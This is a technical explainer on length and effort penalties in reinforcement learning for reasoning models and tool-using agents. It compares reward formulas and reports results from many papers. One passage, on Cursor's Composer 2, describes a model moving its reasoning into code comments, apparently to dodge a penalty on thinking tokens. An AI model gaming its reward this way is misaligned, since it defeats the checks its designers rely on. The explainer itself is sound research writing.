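Changing the token limit can reverse the ranking of two models. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that a seven-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO averaged 51.4% on five mathematics tests with a limit of 3,000 tokens. A model of the same size that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's long solutions averaged 28.5% with that limit and 54.7% with a limit of 8,000.

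If the new checkpoint is more accurate at every token limit, training has improved the reasoning itself. If it is more accurate only at high limits, the gain depends on extra tokens, and the designer has to decide whether it justifies using them. If it is no more accurate at any limit, the extra length is waste, and a length penalty or a tighter limit should remove it with little loss of accuracy.

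Comparing long and short responses to the same question, as Gema and colleagues did, can also help. Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison for self-reflection, in which a model rechecks its work. They sampled 100 responses from R1-Zero for each question on which it sometimes self-reflected. On nearly half of these questions, responses with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without, so more rechecking does not by itself show that the added length is useful.

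### Check 4: look at the cut-off responses

A cut-off response has the maximum length and usually counts as wrong, so a few of them can raise the average length of wrong answers. Suppose 5% of wrong answers run to a limit of 16,000 tokens and the rest average 2,000. The average is then 2,700 tokens, and if the cut-off share doubles, it rises to 3,400, even though the other wrong answers haven't changed. The designer should plot the share of cut-off responses as a separate curve and recompute the average for wrong answers without them.

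Dividing by response length makes it hard to get rid of responses that repeat themselves until they reach the token limit, because training discourages them less per token than any shorter wrong answer. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, such a response is discouraged one sixteenth as strongly per token as a wrong answer of 512 tokens.

The designer then has to read a sample of the cut-off responses. If most are repeating themselves, responses are growing because the model is failing to stop, and a constant divisor is the first thing to try. If most are still making progress, the extra length is probably useful and the limit is cutting it short. How the run scores cut-off responses also affects response length, since leaving them out of the update can make responses longer.

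If the share of cut-off responses is low and steady, the growth comes from responses that finish. If accuracy at equal length has not improved and using a constant divisor has not stopped the growth, the remaining option is to penalize length directly.

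## Choosing a length penalty for single responses

Once a designer has ruled out the update formula as the cause of long responses and found that the extra tokens add little accuracy, they can penalize length in the reward. Some penalties depend only on the number of tokens, some compare a response's length with that of other responses to the same prompt, and some compare it with a target length. This choice largely determines which problems lose accuracy when the penalty is too strong.

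### Formulas for the main penalties

In the formulas below, S is the verifier's 1 or 0 and L is the length of the response in tokens.

Ayoub and colleagues discount the reward for a correct answer by the number of reasoning tokens K, which the model writes between special tags:

R = γ^K × S + F.

F is a separate reward for correct formatting, which they leave undiscounted.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, compare each right answer with the other right answers to the same prompt:

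R = S × (1 − α × σ((L − m)/s)).

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the right answers' lengths, and the sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty is α/2 for a right answer of average length and never more than α, which is always below 1.

*Kimi k1.5* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses the shortest and longest responses in the whole group, right or wrong:

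λ = 0.5 − (L − L_min)/(L_max − L_min).

A right answer scores 1 + wλ, where w sets the strength of the penalty. A wrong answer scores w × min(0, λ), so it can lose reward for being long but cannot gain any for being short.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, write a target of n tokens into each prompt. Their two versions are

R = S − α|n − L| (L1-Exact),

R = S × clip(α(n − L) + 0.5, 0, 1) (L1-Max),

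where the clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. L1-Exact penalizes responses on either side of the target, with α = 0.0003. L1-Max treats the target as a soft maximum. With the same α, a right answer exactly on target scores 0.5, and one about 1,670 tokens over it scores 0.

*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes LASER, which adds a bonus of 0.5 to right answers no longer than a target length. A right answer over the target still gets its ordinary reward, whereas a tight episode limit would count it as wrong.

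Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks with length. Their method, GR3, uses

R = S/(1 + αL/L̄),

where L̄ is the average length of the whole group.

### One group scored three ways

Suppose a model gives four responses to one prompt. Two are right, at 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, and two are wrong, at 500 and 8,000. The table treats every token as a reasoning token and leaves out formatting rewards.

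| Response | No penalty | Discount, γ = 0.9999 | Relative to right answers, α = 0.2 | Relative to whole group, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0.905 | 0.946 | 1.433 |
| Right, 4,000 tokens | 1 | 0.670 | 0.854 | 1.033 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 8,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.500 |

The short right answer scores higher than the long right one under all three penalties. Only the Kimi formula lowers a wrong answer's score for its length, and it does so only for the long one. The short wrong answer never outscores the long right one in this comparison. That is impossible under the discount and the Arora–Zanette penalty, because every right answer scores above 0 and every wrong answer scores 0. It can happen under the Kimi formula if w exceeds 2, because a right answer that is the longest in its group scores 1 − w/2, which is then below 0.

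L1-Exact, however, can score a correct answer below a wrong one. With a target of 500 tokens, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens scores −0.05, while a wrong answer of 500 tokens scores 0.

A right answer can also outscore every wrong one and still become less likely, because training compares each response with the group average. At γ = 0.9995, the right answers above score 0.606 and 0.135, and the average score of all four responses is 0.185, so the long right answer has a negative advantage even though half the group was wrong. Under the Arora–Zanette penalty, a right answer scores at least 1 − α, and the group average cannot exceed the share of right answers. With α = 0.2, a right answer can therefore have a negative advantage only when more than 80% of the group is right.

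### Groups that are all wrong or all right

If all four responses are wrong, the discount and the Arora–Zanette penalty give them all 0, so the group has no effect on training. The Kimi formula gives 0 to the 500-, 1,000- and 4,000-token responses and −0.5 to the 8,000-token response. The average is −0.125, so the three shorter responses get a positive advantage even though they are wrong. On problems the model rarely solves, this kind of penalty can train it to end its attempts early.

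Li and colleagues tried the Kimi penalty but left out the results because training collapsed. They attribute the collapse to adding the penalty to the reward and applying it to failures too. *Kimi k1.5* recommends starting without the penalty, because it can slow early training, and then applying it at constant strength. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes that an earlier method, Short-RL, improved stability by penalizing length only in right answers, and calls the reason an open question. The all-wrong group is one possible explanation. Researchers have not settled on exempting wrong answers, however, since *ERR+* (2026) again penalizes long ones.

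*ERR+* does correct another weakness of the Kimi formula, its sensitivity to a single very long response. If the 8,000-token response above had been 32,000 tokens long, the gap between the two right answers would have shrunk from 0.40 to 0.10. *ERR+* measures each length in standard deviations from the group average, then applies a curve that flattens at both ends.

Wrong answers that are exempt from the length penalty still need to stay in the training update, with a reward of 0. In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, a project that used about 200,000 GPU hours, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested leaving different groups of failures out of the update. They rewarded right answers of up to 4,000 tokens and allowed responses to run to 16,000. When they removed every wrong answer, the only remaining contrast was between short and long right answers. After about 400 steps, response length collapsed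 and the model stopped reasoning.

When every response is right, the rewards differ only by length. Arora and Zanette show that GRPO's division by the standard deviation then cancels the strength of the penalty. Suppose the rewards spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The average is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so the shortest answer has an advantage of

(α/2)/(α/√12) = √3,

whatever α is. A weight of 0.05 pushes as hard as one of 0.4. When they tried this division, responses shortened rapidly and accuracy fell sharply, so their method subtracts an average and does not divide.

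A discount has the same problem. For γ near 1, γ^L is close to 1 − (1 − γ)L, and the division cancels the factor 1 − γ. A designer who adds any length penalty to GRPO should turn off the division or drop groups where every answer is right, as Li and colleagues do.

### Why one discount treats problems unequally

At γ = 0.9999, a right answer keeps 90% of its reward after 1,000 tokens and 37% after 10,000. If an easy problem normally takes 1,000 tokens and a hard one 10,000, halving the response length increases the expected discounted reward on the easy problem when it loses less than 5% of the successes, and on the hard one when it loses less than 39%.

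A designer who pays by the token may want the stronger pressure on the hard response, because halving it saves 5,000 tokens and halving the easy one saves only 500. That pressure is a poor fit for a designer who wants to remove waste without solving fewer hard problems.

The Arora–Zanette penalty avoids the problem by measuring length in standard deviations. Right answers of 10,000 and 40,000 tokens get the same rewards as right answers of 1,000 and 4,000, or of 100 and 400. But this means that saving 300 tokens on a trivial question raises the reward as much as saving 30,000 on a hard one. The penalty also keeps favoring shorter responses throughout training, because the average falls as responses shorten and the shortest right answer still gets the highest reward. A relative penalty should therefore do the most damage on easy problems, and an absolute one on hard problems.

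Another approach is to penalize length less on prompts the model is less likely to solve. ALP, one of the methods compared in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, multiplies the penalty per token by the fraction of responses in the group that are correct, counting at least one as correct even if none are. With 16 responses, the penalty per token is therefore 16 times larger when all of them are correct than when only one is.

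*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan et al., 2026) applies the same idea within a response. It splits the reasoning into segments and estimates the chance of success Φ at each boundary by forcing the model to answer from there several times. A segment earns credit for raising Φ and loses roughly (1 − γ)Φ, where γ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. The penalty for a long segment is 0.01 when the chance of success is 10%, and 0.09 when it is 90%. The model can therefore explore with little penalty when it is unlikely to succeed, but is penalized more for continuing once it has nearly solved the problem.

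With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, *SHAPE* averaged 54.7% on five mathematics tests using 4,165 tokens, compared with 52.1% and 6,111 tokens for plain GRPO. An earlier method that also rewards progress but doesn't penalize length reached 51.9% with 4,632 tokens, so much of the shortening may come from rewarding progress rather than from the discount.

### Experiments with a discounted reward

Ayoub and colleagues trained four models using GRPO, with and without a discount. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on MATH, with three random seeds for each run. They trained two larger models, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B, on competition problems and tested them on four other sets. For each model, they looked at the discounted runs that matched the undiscounted run's accuracy in training and chose the one with the shortest responses.

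| Model and test | Accuracy, undiscounted → discounted | Average tokens | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% → 91.1% | 218 → 170 | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% → 81.1% | 125 → 109 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% → 64.6% | 491 → 385 | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% → 24.8% | 328 → 258 | 22% |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% → 61.0% | 1,134 → 716 | 37% |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% → 19.3% | 1,264 → 800 | 37% |
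| Phi-4, Minerva | 28.5% → 29.9% | 554 → 318 | 43% |
| Phi-4, OlympiadBench | 36.9% → 35.7% | 1,060 → 708 | 33% |

Qwen2.5 14B showed a similar pattern, with responses 14% to 22% shorter. Its accuracy rose by 9.5 points on AMC 2023 and fell by 0.4 points on OlympiadBench.

The GSM8K and MATH results are reliable because they average three training runs and many test problems. The large gains on the AMC and AIME contests are much less certain. AMC 2023 has about 40 problems, so a ten-point gain is about four more correct answers. On OlympiadBench, the largest of the four sets, both models lost a little accuracy.

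The experiments also cover only short responses. The average length never exceeds 1,300 tokens, and the training limit was at most 4,096. The experiments show that a discount can shorten responses of a few hundred tokens by a fifth or more without measurable harm to performance, but they don't test reasoning that runs to 10,000 tokens. A γ chosen on GSM8K would not suit reasoning that long. At γ = 0.999, a right answer keeps 82% of its reward after 200 tokens and less than 0.01% after 10,000.

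Ayoub and colleagues also trained Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K with a range of discount factors, and found that lower values of γ kept shortening responses but could also reduce accuracy. When they discounted the whole response, including the final answer, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out tags that the verifier needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

### Results for relative penalties

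Arora and Zanette trained two DeepSeek-R1 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, for only 100 steps on 3,200 problems. With a penalty weight α of 0.1, the 7B model's responses on MATH fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by 1 point. With α = 0.2, its responses on AIME 2024 fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and its accuracy fell by 2 points, which could be chance because the test has only 30 problems. The highest weight, 0.4, shortened responses quickly and lowered accuracy more.

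Training with α = 0, which applies no length penalty, also shortened responses on MATH and AIME. Compared with that run, α = 0.2 cut token use by 77% on GSM8K but only 22% on AIME. The penalty therefore had the most effect on the easy problems, as a relative penalty should.

With longer training, the same penalty greatly reduced accuracy on easier problems. Li and colleagues trained a model with it for 800 steps, using α = 0.2. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 41.3%, about the same as plain GRPO's 41.0%, but on the much easier MATH-500 it was 60.5%, against 87.2% for plain GRPO. Liu and colleagues also found large losses on MATH-500 and smaller ones on AIME.

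These two comparisons may not have tested the penalty fairly. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, raising the penalty's strength, α, from 0.05 to 0.4 shortened the average response on MATH-500 only from 1,193 tokens to 1,069. In Li and colleagues' comparison, raising α from 0.01 to 0.2 shortened it only from 1,349 to 1,265. An eightfold or twentyfold increase in α should shorten responses more than that, unless GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancelled the effect. Both groups trained with GRPO, and if they kept the division, they used a setting that the penalty's designers had warned against.

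GR3 is also relative, but it drops groups in which every answer is right, where GRPO's division would cancel the strength of the penalty. On the example group, with the α of 0.33 that Li and colleagues chose, it gives the right answers 0.91 and 0.72. They compared it with plain GRPO on the 7B DeepSeek-R1 model:

| Test | Original model | Plain GRPO | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.4%, 13,213 tokens | 57.1%, 11,079 tokens | 60.1%, 7,923 tokens |
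| AIME 2025 | 39.4%, 14,032 tokens | 44.7%, 12,540 tokens | 46.9%, 8,582 tokens |
| MATH-500 | 92.1%, 3,994 tokens | 92.1%, 5,006 tokens | 94.0%, 1,764 tokens |

The plain GRPO column is the right comparison for GR3, because further training raised AIME accuracy even without a length penalty. Compared with plain GRPO, GR3 used about 30% fewer tokens on the AIME tests and 65% fewer on MATH-500, and was slightly more accurate on all three. On a programming test, GR3 used 32% fewer tokens and scored 41.6%, while plain GRPO scored 42.4%.

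Because GR3 multiplies the reward, it also works when the reward is a graded score instead of 1 or 0. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B using a reward model learned from human preferences, which tends to give long answers higher scores. On a chat benchmark, plain GRPO raised the score from 77.2 to 90.6 and doubled the average length to 2,343 tokens. GR3 reached 92.8 with 1,178 tokens, almost exactly the original length.

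### Results for targets and budgets

Aggarwal and Welleck trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for 700 steps, with length targets drawn at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens, to produce L1-Exact. A further 120 steps of training produced L1-Max. Average length came within about 3% of the target on mathematics problems, but the error was 20% to 40% on other subjects. Each doubling of length raised accuracy by roughly the same number of points.

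L1-Exact was about 1 point less accurate than a model trained from the same starting model with the same 4,000-token limit but no length target. The gap came mainly from AIME, where the model without a target could write longer solutions. L1-Max was as accurate as the model without a target.

Budgets are useful when the user has to choose between speed and accuracy for each request. The South Korean company Naver used both penalties to train its reasoning model. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 steps with L1-Exact and about 100 with L1-Max, using only five budgets between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens. Using so few budgets may have helped keep rewards stable, since Liu and colleagues found that L1-Max rewards fluctuated badly with a 16,384-token limit, where random targets are spread thinly.

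LASER needs no budget in the prompt, but the designer must pick one target length for all problems. A variant, LASER-D, sets separate targets for easy, medium and hard prompts, classifying each prompt by how many responses in its group are correct. Every 20 steps or so, it samples responses to about 500 problems and finds, for each difficulty level, the shortest length at which at least one correct answer per group should fit. This adds 3.5% to the computation.

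Liu and colleagues compared several penalties on the 1.5B DeepSeek-R1 model. The token counts average four mathematics tests:

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.9% | 28.9% | 10,177 |
| Episode limit of 8,192 | 81.8% | 24.8% | 2,915 |
| Arora–Zanette penalty, α = 0.2 | 78.1% | 28.1% | 3,085 |
| L1-Max, 4,096 | 79.7% | 20.0% | 1,245 |
| LASER, target 4,096 | 83.9% | 31.0% | 3,636 |
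| LASER-D, smallest target 4,096 | 84.2% | 34.2% | 3,520 |

The absolute limit and the budget lost the most accuracy on AIME, and the relative penalty lost the most on MATH-500. LASER avoided both losses, probably because it gives no extra reward for shortening a response that is already under the target and never marks a correct answer wrong for being long. The gains over the original model are harder to interpret, because the comparison doesn't include a run with the same training but no length penalty. The plain GRPO results above suggest that such a run would also have improved on AIME.

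### Whether shortening is free

Ayoub and colleagues claim that a designer can shorten responses up to some threshold without losing accuracy, but their theorem on Blackwell optimality supports this only where several policies tie for the highest accuracy. Arora and Zanette's result sounds stronger. They prove that the best policy under their penalty is always right, but they assume a model that can learn to answer every prompt correctly every time. No problem is hard for such a model, so the proof is weak evidence about real models.

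The best support for the claim comes from *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, which trained three models with length penalties of many strengths and otherwise matched settings. In many of the comparisons, accuracy rose with average length, peaked at an intermediate length, and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 19.5% without a penalty, using over 12,000 tokens, and 24.7% with a well-chosen ALP penalty, using about 6,600. For Qwen3-1.7B, however, the run without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalized run.

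In the same study, the researchers also sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was right. As reasoning got longer, the most common answer was right on more problems, but individual answers became more scattered. This accuracy kept rising even where the accuracy of single answers had stopped rising or begun to fall. A length penalty can therefore lower accuracy for a product that samples 64 answers and takes a vote, even if it doesn't for one that samples a single answer.

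The main evidence of a trade-off between response length and accuracy comes from hard problems. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the 8,192-token limit lowered average accuracy on four tests by 1.6 points, but lowered accuracy on AIME by 4.1. A limit of 4,096 lowered AIME accuracy by 9.7 points. At the start of training, more than 75% of the model's AIME responses exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH-500. Li and colleagues tested four published 7B models trained to give short responses. All four scored below the original model on AIME 2025, some slightly and others clearly.

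A stronger model's responses may also contain less that can be cut without losing accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained the 32B DeepSeek-R1 model with a variant of LASER-D that penalizes long wrong answers less. Its responses became 38% shorter, and its average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 79.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training problems were too easy for the model.

The results support the claim for moderate shortening and average accuracy. They don't support a single threshold for a mixed set of problems, because each prompt has its own. A fixed discount can pass the threshold on hard prompts while responses to easy ones are still longer than necessary. If one problem in ten is hard, losing 10 points of accuracy on those lowers the average by only 1 point, which a designer could easily mistake for noise.

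### Tuning the strength

Ayoub and colleagues tune the other settings without a discount and then search for the lowest γ that preserves training accuracy, as described earlier. They add three steps to keep training stable and the comparison fair, and these work for most other penalties too:

1. Separate the reasoning from the answer, and charge only for the reasoning.
2. Limit how fast the policy can change. They penalize drift from a reference model and replace that model with the current policy at regular intervals. The policy can then shorten its responses a long way in total, but not so quickly that it forgets how to reason.
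3. Match the number of tokens that each run trains on. If the penalty makes responses 22% shorter, a run with 8 responses per prompt needs about 10 to see as many tokens.
It is easiest to search for γ on a logarithmic scale of 1 − γ. If the answer lies between 0.00001 and 0.001, the first value to try is 0.0001, and four runs narrow the range to a factor of about 1.3. The search has a drawback when accuracy peaks at an intermediate length, because it continues past the peak until accuracy is back at its starting level. In the Qwen3-4B-Base example, it would accept any run that scored 19.5% and could discard the one that scored 24.7%. The designer should keep every checkpoint and choose afterwards.

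Matching tokens also gives the penalized run more attempts at each problem. Wu and colleagues found that raising the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 24 made responses shorten faster and improved final accuracy in mathematics. The extra responses, rather than the penalty, may therefore make the penalized run look better. Repeating that run with the original number of responses separates the two effects.

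Li and colleagues choose GR3's strength, α, without a full run for each value. In a short trial at the start of training, they check whether a right answer of average length would still have an advantage of at least zero. They pick the largest α for which this holds in at least 99.9% of cases. The same check works for a discount or any other penalty, and it would catch a setting like γ = 0.9995 in the example group, where a long right answer got a negative advantage.

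The choice of training problems also matters. Wu and colleagues split their prompts by whether the model solved them more than half the time. Training only on the harder half made response length collapse early and lowered accuracy. Training on the easier half was stable, and accuracy on AIME 2025 was as good as with the full set. They attribute the collapse to the length penalty on wrong answers, but their reward gave wrong answers 0 at any length. Their other explanation, that right answers were too rare and the few that earned a reward were short, fits better.

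Before choosing a strength, the designer should test each candidate on easy and hard problems separately and under several token limits. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the Kimi penalty gave the best results when the model had 2,000 tokens at test time but lowered accuracy when the model had 32,000. With LASER, accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell at first and then recovered as training continued, so a designer who tested it during the early drop would have rejected a penalty that later worked.

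## Charging agents for time over many turns

In each *turn*, a language model working as an agent writes some reasoning and one or more *tool calls*, such as web searches or commands to run, and then receives the results. A penalty on the tokens it writes misses much of the time and compute a run takes, because the agent also waits for tools and rereads a growing record of earlier results. The designer therefore has to decide what to measure before setting the size of the penalty.

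### Tokens, calls, turns, money or clock time

Suppose an agent is looking for a setting that could be in any of ten files. It can open them one at a time or request all ten in a single turn. Each request takes 100 tokens and one second to write. Each file takes four seconds to arrive and adds 1,000 tokens to the record, which starts with a 2,000-token prompt. The costs in the table use the prices that *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists for Cursor's coding model Composer 2.5: $0.50 per million new input tokens, $0.20 per million cached input tokens, and $2.50 per million output tokens.

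| Unit, leaving out the text of the answer | Ten files in sequence | Ten files at once | In sequence, found in the third file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns, including the one that answers | 11 | 2 | 4 |
| Tool calls | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Tokens written | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Tokens read and written, over all turns | 83,500 | 16,000 | 14,900 |
| Money | 2.3 cents | 0.9 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Clock time | 50 seconds | 14 seconds | 15 seconds |

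A charge per turn favours requesting all ten files at once, even when seven turn out to be useless, while a charge per call favours opening them one at a time and stopping once the setting is found. If the setting is equally likely to be in any of the files, the sequential search opens 5.5 files on average and takes about 28 seconds. A designer whose users are waiting would prefer the parallel search, and one who pays for every call would prefer the sequential search.

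Steps, tokens and elapsed time don't change in proportion in deployed models either. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reports that its M2.5 model used 5% fewer tokens per task than M2.1 on a test of real software issues but finished 27% sooner, partly because it made more calls in parallel. Cursor's results for its own coding benchmark list Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest effort setting with 96 steps and about 63,000 tokens per task, and Opus 4.8 with 60 steps and about 77,000 tokens. Opus 4.8 would therefore receive a smaller penalty than Opus 4.7 if the penalty were per step, but a larger one if it were per token.

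A limit on turns can have the same effect as a penalty per turn. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* describes models that search a codebase with up to eight parallel calls per turn and at most four turns, the last of which gives the answer. In earlier tests, raising the number of searches per turn from four to eight cut the turns spent searching from six to four with no loss of performance. If the model used every available search, the total number of searches would have risen from 24 to 32, so the change reduced waiting time but not necessarily the amount of searching.

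Counting steps is harder when one agent delegates to others. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* uses a measure called Critical Steps, which adds the main agent's steps at each stage to those of the subagent that takes the most steps. If the main agent takes one step to start three subagents, and they take 4, 6 and 10 steps, the total is 21 steps but only 11 are critical. Splitting the ten-step job into two jobs of five lowers the critical count to 7, while splitting only the four-step job leaves it at 11.

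This measure gives no credit for subagents that don't shorten the wait. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, warns that a simple bonus for parallel work can lead the main agent to start subagents that do nothing useful. But critical steps are only a substitute for time. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) uses a similar count to describe its agents, though not to reward them, and notes that such counts leave out slow tools, communication and competition for computing resources.

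A penalty on clock time accounts for delays during a run. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, describes a reward that compares a run's duration with a reference time and falls as the run takes longer. This reward can favour parallel tool calls without counting them, because they shorten the run. But it is noisy, since two otherwise identical runs get different rewards if a search engine responds slowly to one of them.

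The size of a clock-time penalty can be based on users' behaviour. Cognition (2026) measured how long people waited for SWE-check, a bug-finding model, before switching to something else, and fitted the latency penalty to the distribution of those times. A delay then reduces the reward most at the point where most people give up.

### Kimi-Researcher's decay factor

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes a research agent that averages 23 reasoning steps per task and charges for time by the step. If a run of T steps ends in a correct answer with reward r, step i receives

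r × γ^(T−i).

Moonshot AI specifies only that γ is between 0 and 1. With r = 1 and γ = 0.95, the rewards are:

| Step | Run of 5 steps | Run of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Fifth | 1 | 0.46 |
| Next to last | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Last | 1 | 1 |

The exponent T − i is the number of steps remaining after step i. The last step has an exponent of 0, so it gets the full reward however long the run was. This is the usual discounted return, measured from each step onwards. The alternative is to compute one discounted reward for the whole run and apply it to every token. At γ = 0.95, the correct answer at the end of a 20-step run would then get 0.38 of the full reward, and training could discourage that answer because of searches the agent had already made.

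The decay still affects the decision to stop, as the discount does in *CaRT*. At γ = 0.95, another search increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than about 5% of its current value.

The formula is less precise about which steps were wasteful. If steps 15 to 19 of a run were pointless repetition, step 19 still gets 0.95, while a well-chosen opening query gets 0.38. Training can correct this only by averaging over many runs, because good opening queries should lead to success in fewer steps more often than bad ones.

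Moonshot AI applies the decay only to correct runs. If wrong answers earned −1 and the decay applied to them too, the first step would get −0.81 in a 5-step failure and −0.38 in a 20-step failure. Training would then favour longer failures, for the same reason that a discounted penalty rewards delay in *Skiing*.

The agent nevertheless worked better when it took more steps. Without memory management, search results can overflow an agent's context, the text it can take in at once, within ten iterations. Moonshot AI added a mechanism that keeps important information and discards unneeded documents, which allowed runs of more than 50 iterations. In an early comparison, a model trained with this mechanism used 30% more iterations, gathered more information and performed better.

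The comparison changed the memory but not γ, so it doesn't test the decay. It does suggest that the context limit had been cutting useful research short, and that a designer can want longer runs while still reducing the reward for each extra step. How compatible these aims are depends on γ. Going from 20 steps to 26 multiplies the first step's reward by 0.74 at γ = 0.95, so a 50% success rate would have to rise to 68% to make up for the smaller reward. At γ = 0.99, a rise to about 53% would be enough.

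### Composer 2's nonlinear penalty

Cursor's technical report on Composer 2, from March 2026, takes a different approach. Cursor first combines six quantities into one measure of effort, x. These are the tokens spent on thinking, on tool calls, on tool output and on the final message, together with the number of tool calls and the number of turns, each with its own weight. The penalty is

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1)/(k(1 − q)),

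where k and q control its shape. Its slope, the price of one more unit of effort, is

C′(x) = (1 + kx)^(−q).

The first unit therefore costs about 1, and later units cost less. At q = 0 the price never falls and the penalty is simply x. A larger q makes the price fall further, and a larger k makes it fall sooner. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the penalty is 2(√(1 + x) − 1):

| Effort x | Total penalty | Price of one more unit |
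|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 24 | 8 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 18 | 0.10 |

Going from 0 to 3 units adds 2 to the penalty, while going from 96 to 99 adds 0.3. Cursor chose this shape because users notice extra effort more on an easy request that needs only a few tool calls than on a task that takes hundreds. A constant penalty per unit, if large enough to matter on the easy request, could make the long task not worth attempting.

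A discount can remove at most the reward for success, but Cursor's penalty grows without limit when q = 0.5. If it also applies to failed runs, it favours giving up early on hopeless tasks, as any per-step penalty does. Like a discount, it favours variable effort. A policy that always uses 24 units gets a penalty of 8, while one that is equally likely to use 0 or 48 gets an average penalty of 6.

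Cursor reports that such penalties led the model to learn efficient habits, such as making tool calls in parallel. The formula explains why, since parallel calls take fewer turns and so incur a smaller penalty. If each turn has weight 1, each call has weight 0.1 and tokens are left out, opening the ten files in sequence gives x = 12 and a penalty of 5.2, while opening them together gives x = 3 and a penalty of 2. Cursor publishes no matching run without the penalty, so the size of the effect is unknown.

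During training, Cursor also saw the model start to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at times use only the terminal. It added further rewards to correct such habits. Cursor doesn't blame the length penalty, but a model could evade a heavy weight on thinking tokens by moving its reasoning into code comments, if tokens there carry less weight. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a similar effect, in which tight control of tool calls shifts the overhead to planning or verification.

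Composer 2.5, released in May, followed the same recipe. In independent tests cited in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, it took 6.7 minutes per task, compared with 8.8 for Claude Opus 4.8 at medium effort and 17.7 at maximum effort. The models and their surrounding software differ in many ways, so little of this gap can confidently be credited to the penalty.

### Charges on coding and research agents later in 2026

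Agents do use more tokens when training leaves them free. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Doing More with Less Tokens*, trained three coding agents on 640 software tasks with plain GRPO and with their own method, HERO, which charges for tokens. They count everything the agent reads and writes on every turn. The table gives the share of 500 test issues solved and the average number of tokens per issue:

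| Model | Before training | Plain GRPO | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32.8%, 4.5 million | 37.4%, 6.8 million | 40.0%, 4.5 million |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.0%, 4.5 million | 47.0%, 5.9 million | 49.2%, 3.5 million |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 57.2%, 2.9 million | 59.2%, 5.2 million | 60.6%, 2.7 million |

HERO's lead over GRPO in solved issues is only 1.4 to 2.6 points, which is small for a test of this size, even averaged over three runs. The difference in tokens is much larger. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* describes similar growth in another coding model, which learned to take more turns on hard problems but also overthought and checked its work too much in everyday use.

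HERO prioritizes solving the task over saving tokens in three ways. It applies the token penalty only when more than 60% of the runs in a group solve the task, and the penalty reaches half strength at 80% and full strength at 100%. It compares each run's token count with the median for runs with the same outcome, solved or unsolved, because failed runs are usually longer and a shared median would mostly measure success again. Finally, it never gives a solved run a negative advantage or an unsolved run a positive one.

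Penalizing each tool call can fail more abruptly. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, trained agents to answer research questions with a web search, a page reader, Python and a file reader. They compared their method with OTC-PO, an earlier method that measures each run against the shortest correct run in its group. That standard tightens as the agent learns to make fewer calls. After 300 training steps with OTC-PO, a 27-billion-parameter model had almost stopped using tools, averaging 0.01 calls per run.

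*CARE-PO* instead sets a budget for each task before training and never changes it. A separate model reduces a known successful run to its essential steps, which give the budget, and lists the evidence that those steps uncover. A correct answer then earns

1 + 0.5 × tanh(β(1 − u)), where u = calls/budget + share of the evidence not found.

A repeated call counts twice. β depends on whether the prompt asks for low or high effort, so users can choose between two levels of thoroughness after training. With β = 1 and a budget of four calls, a correct answer that uses four calls and finds all the evidence earns a reward of 1. Using eight calls lowers the reward to 0.62, and finding all the evidence in two raises it to 1.23. An agent that makes two calls and finds half the evidence also earns 1, the same as for finding all of it in four, so it gains nothing by skipping research.

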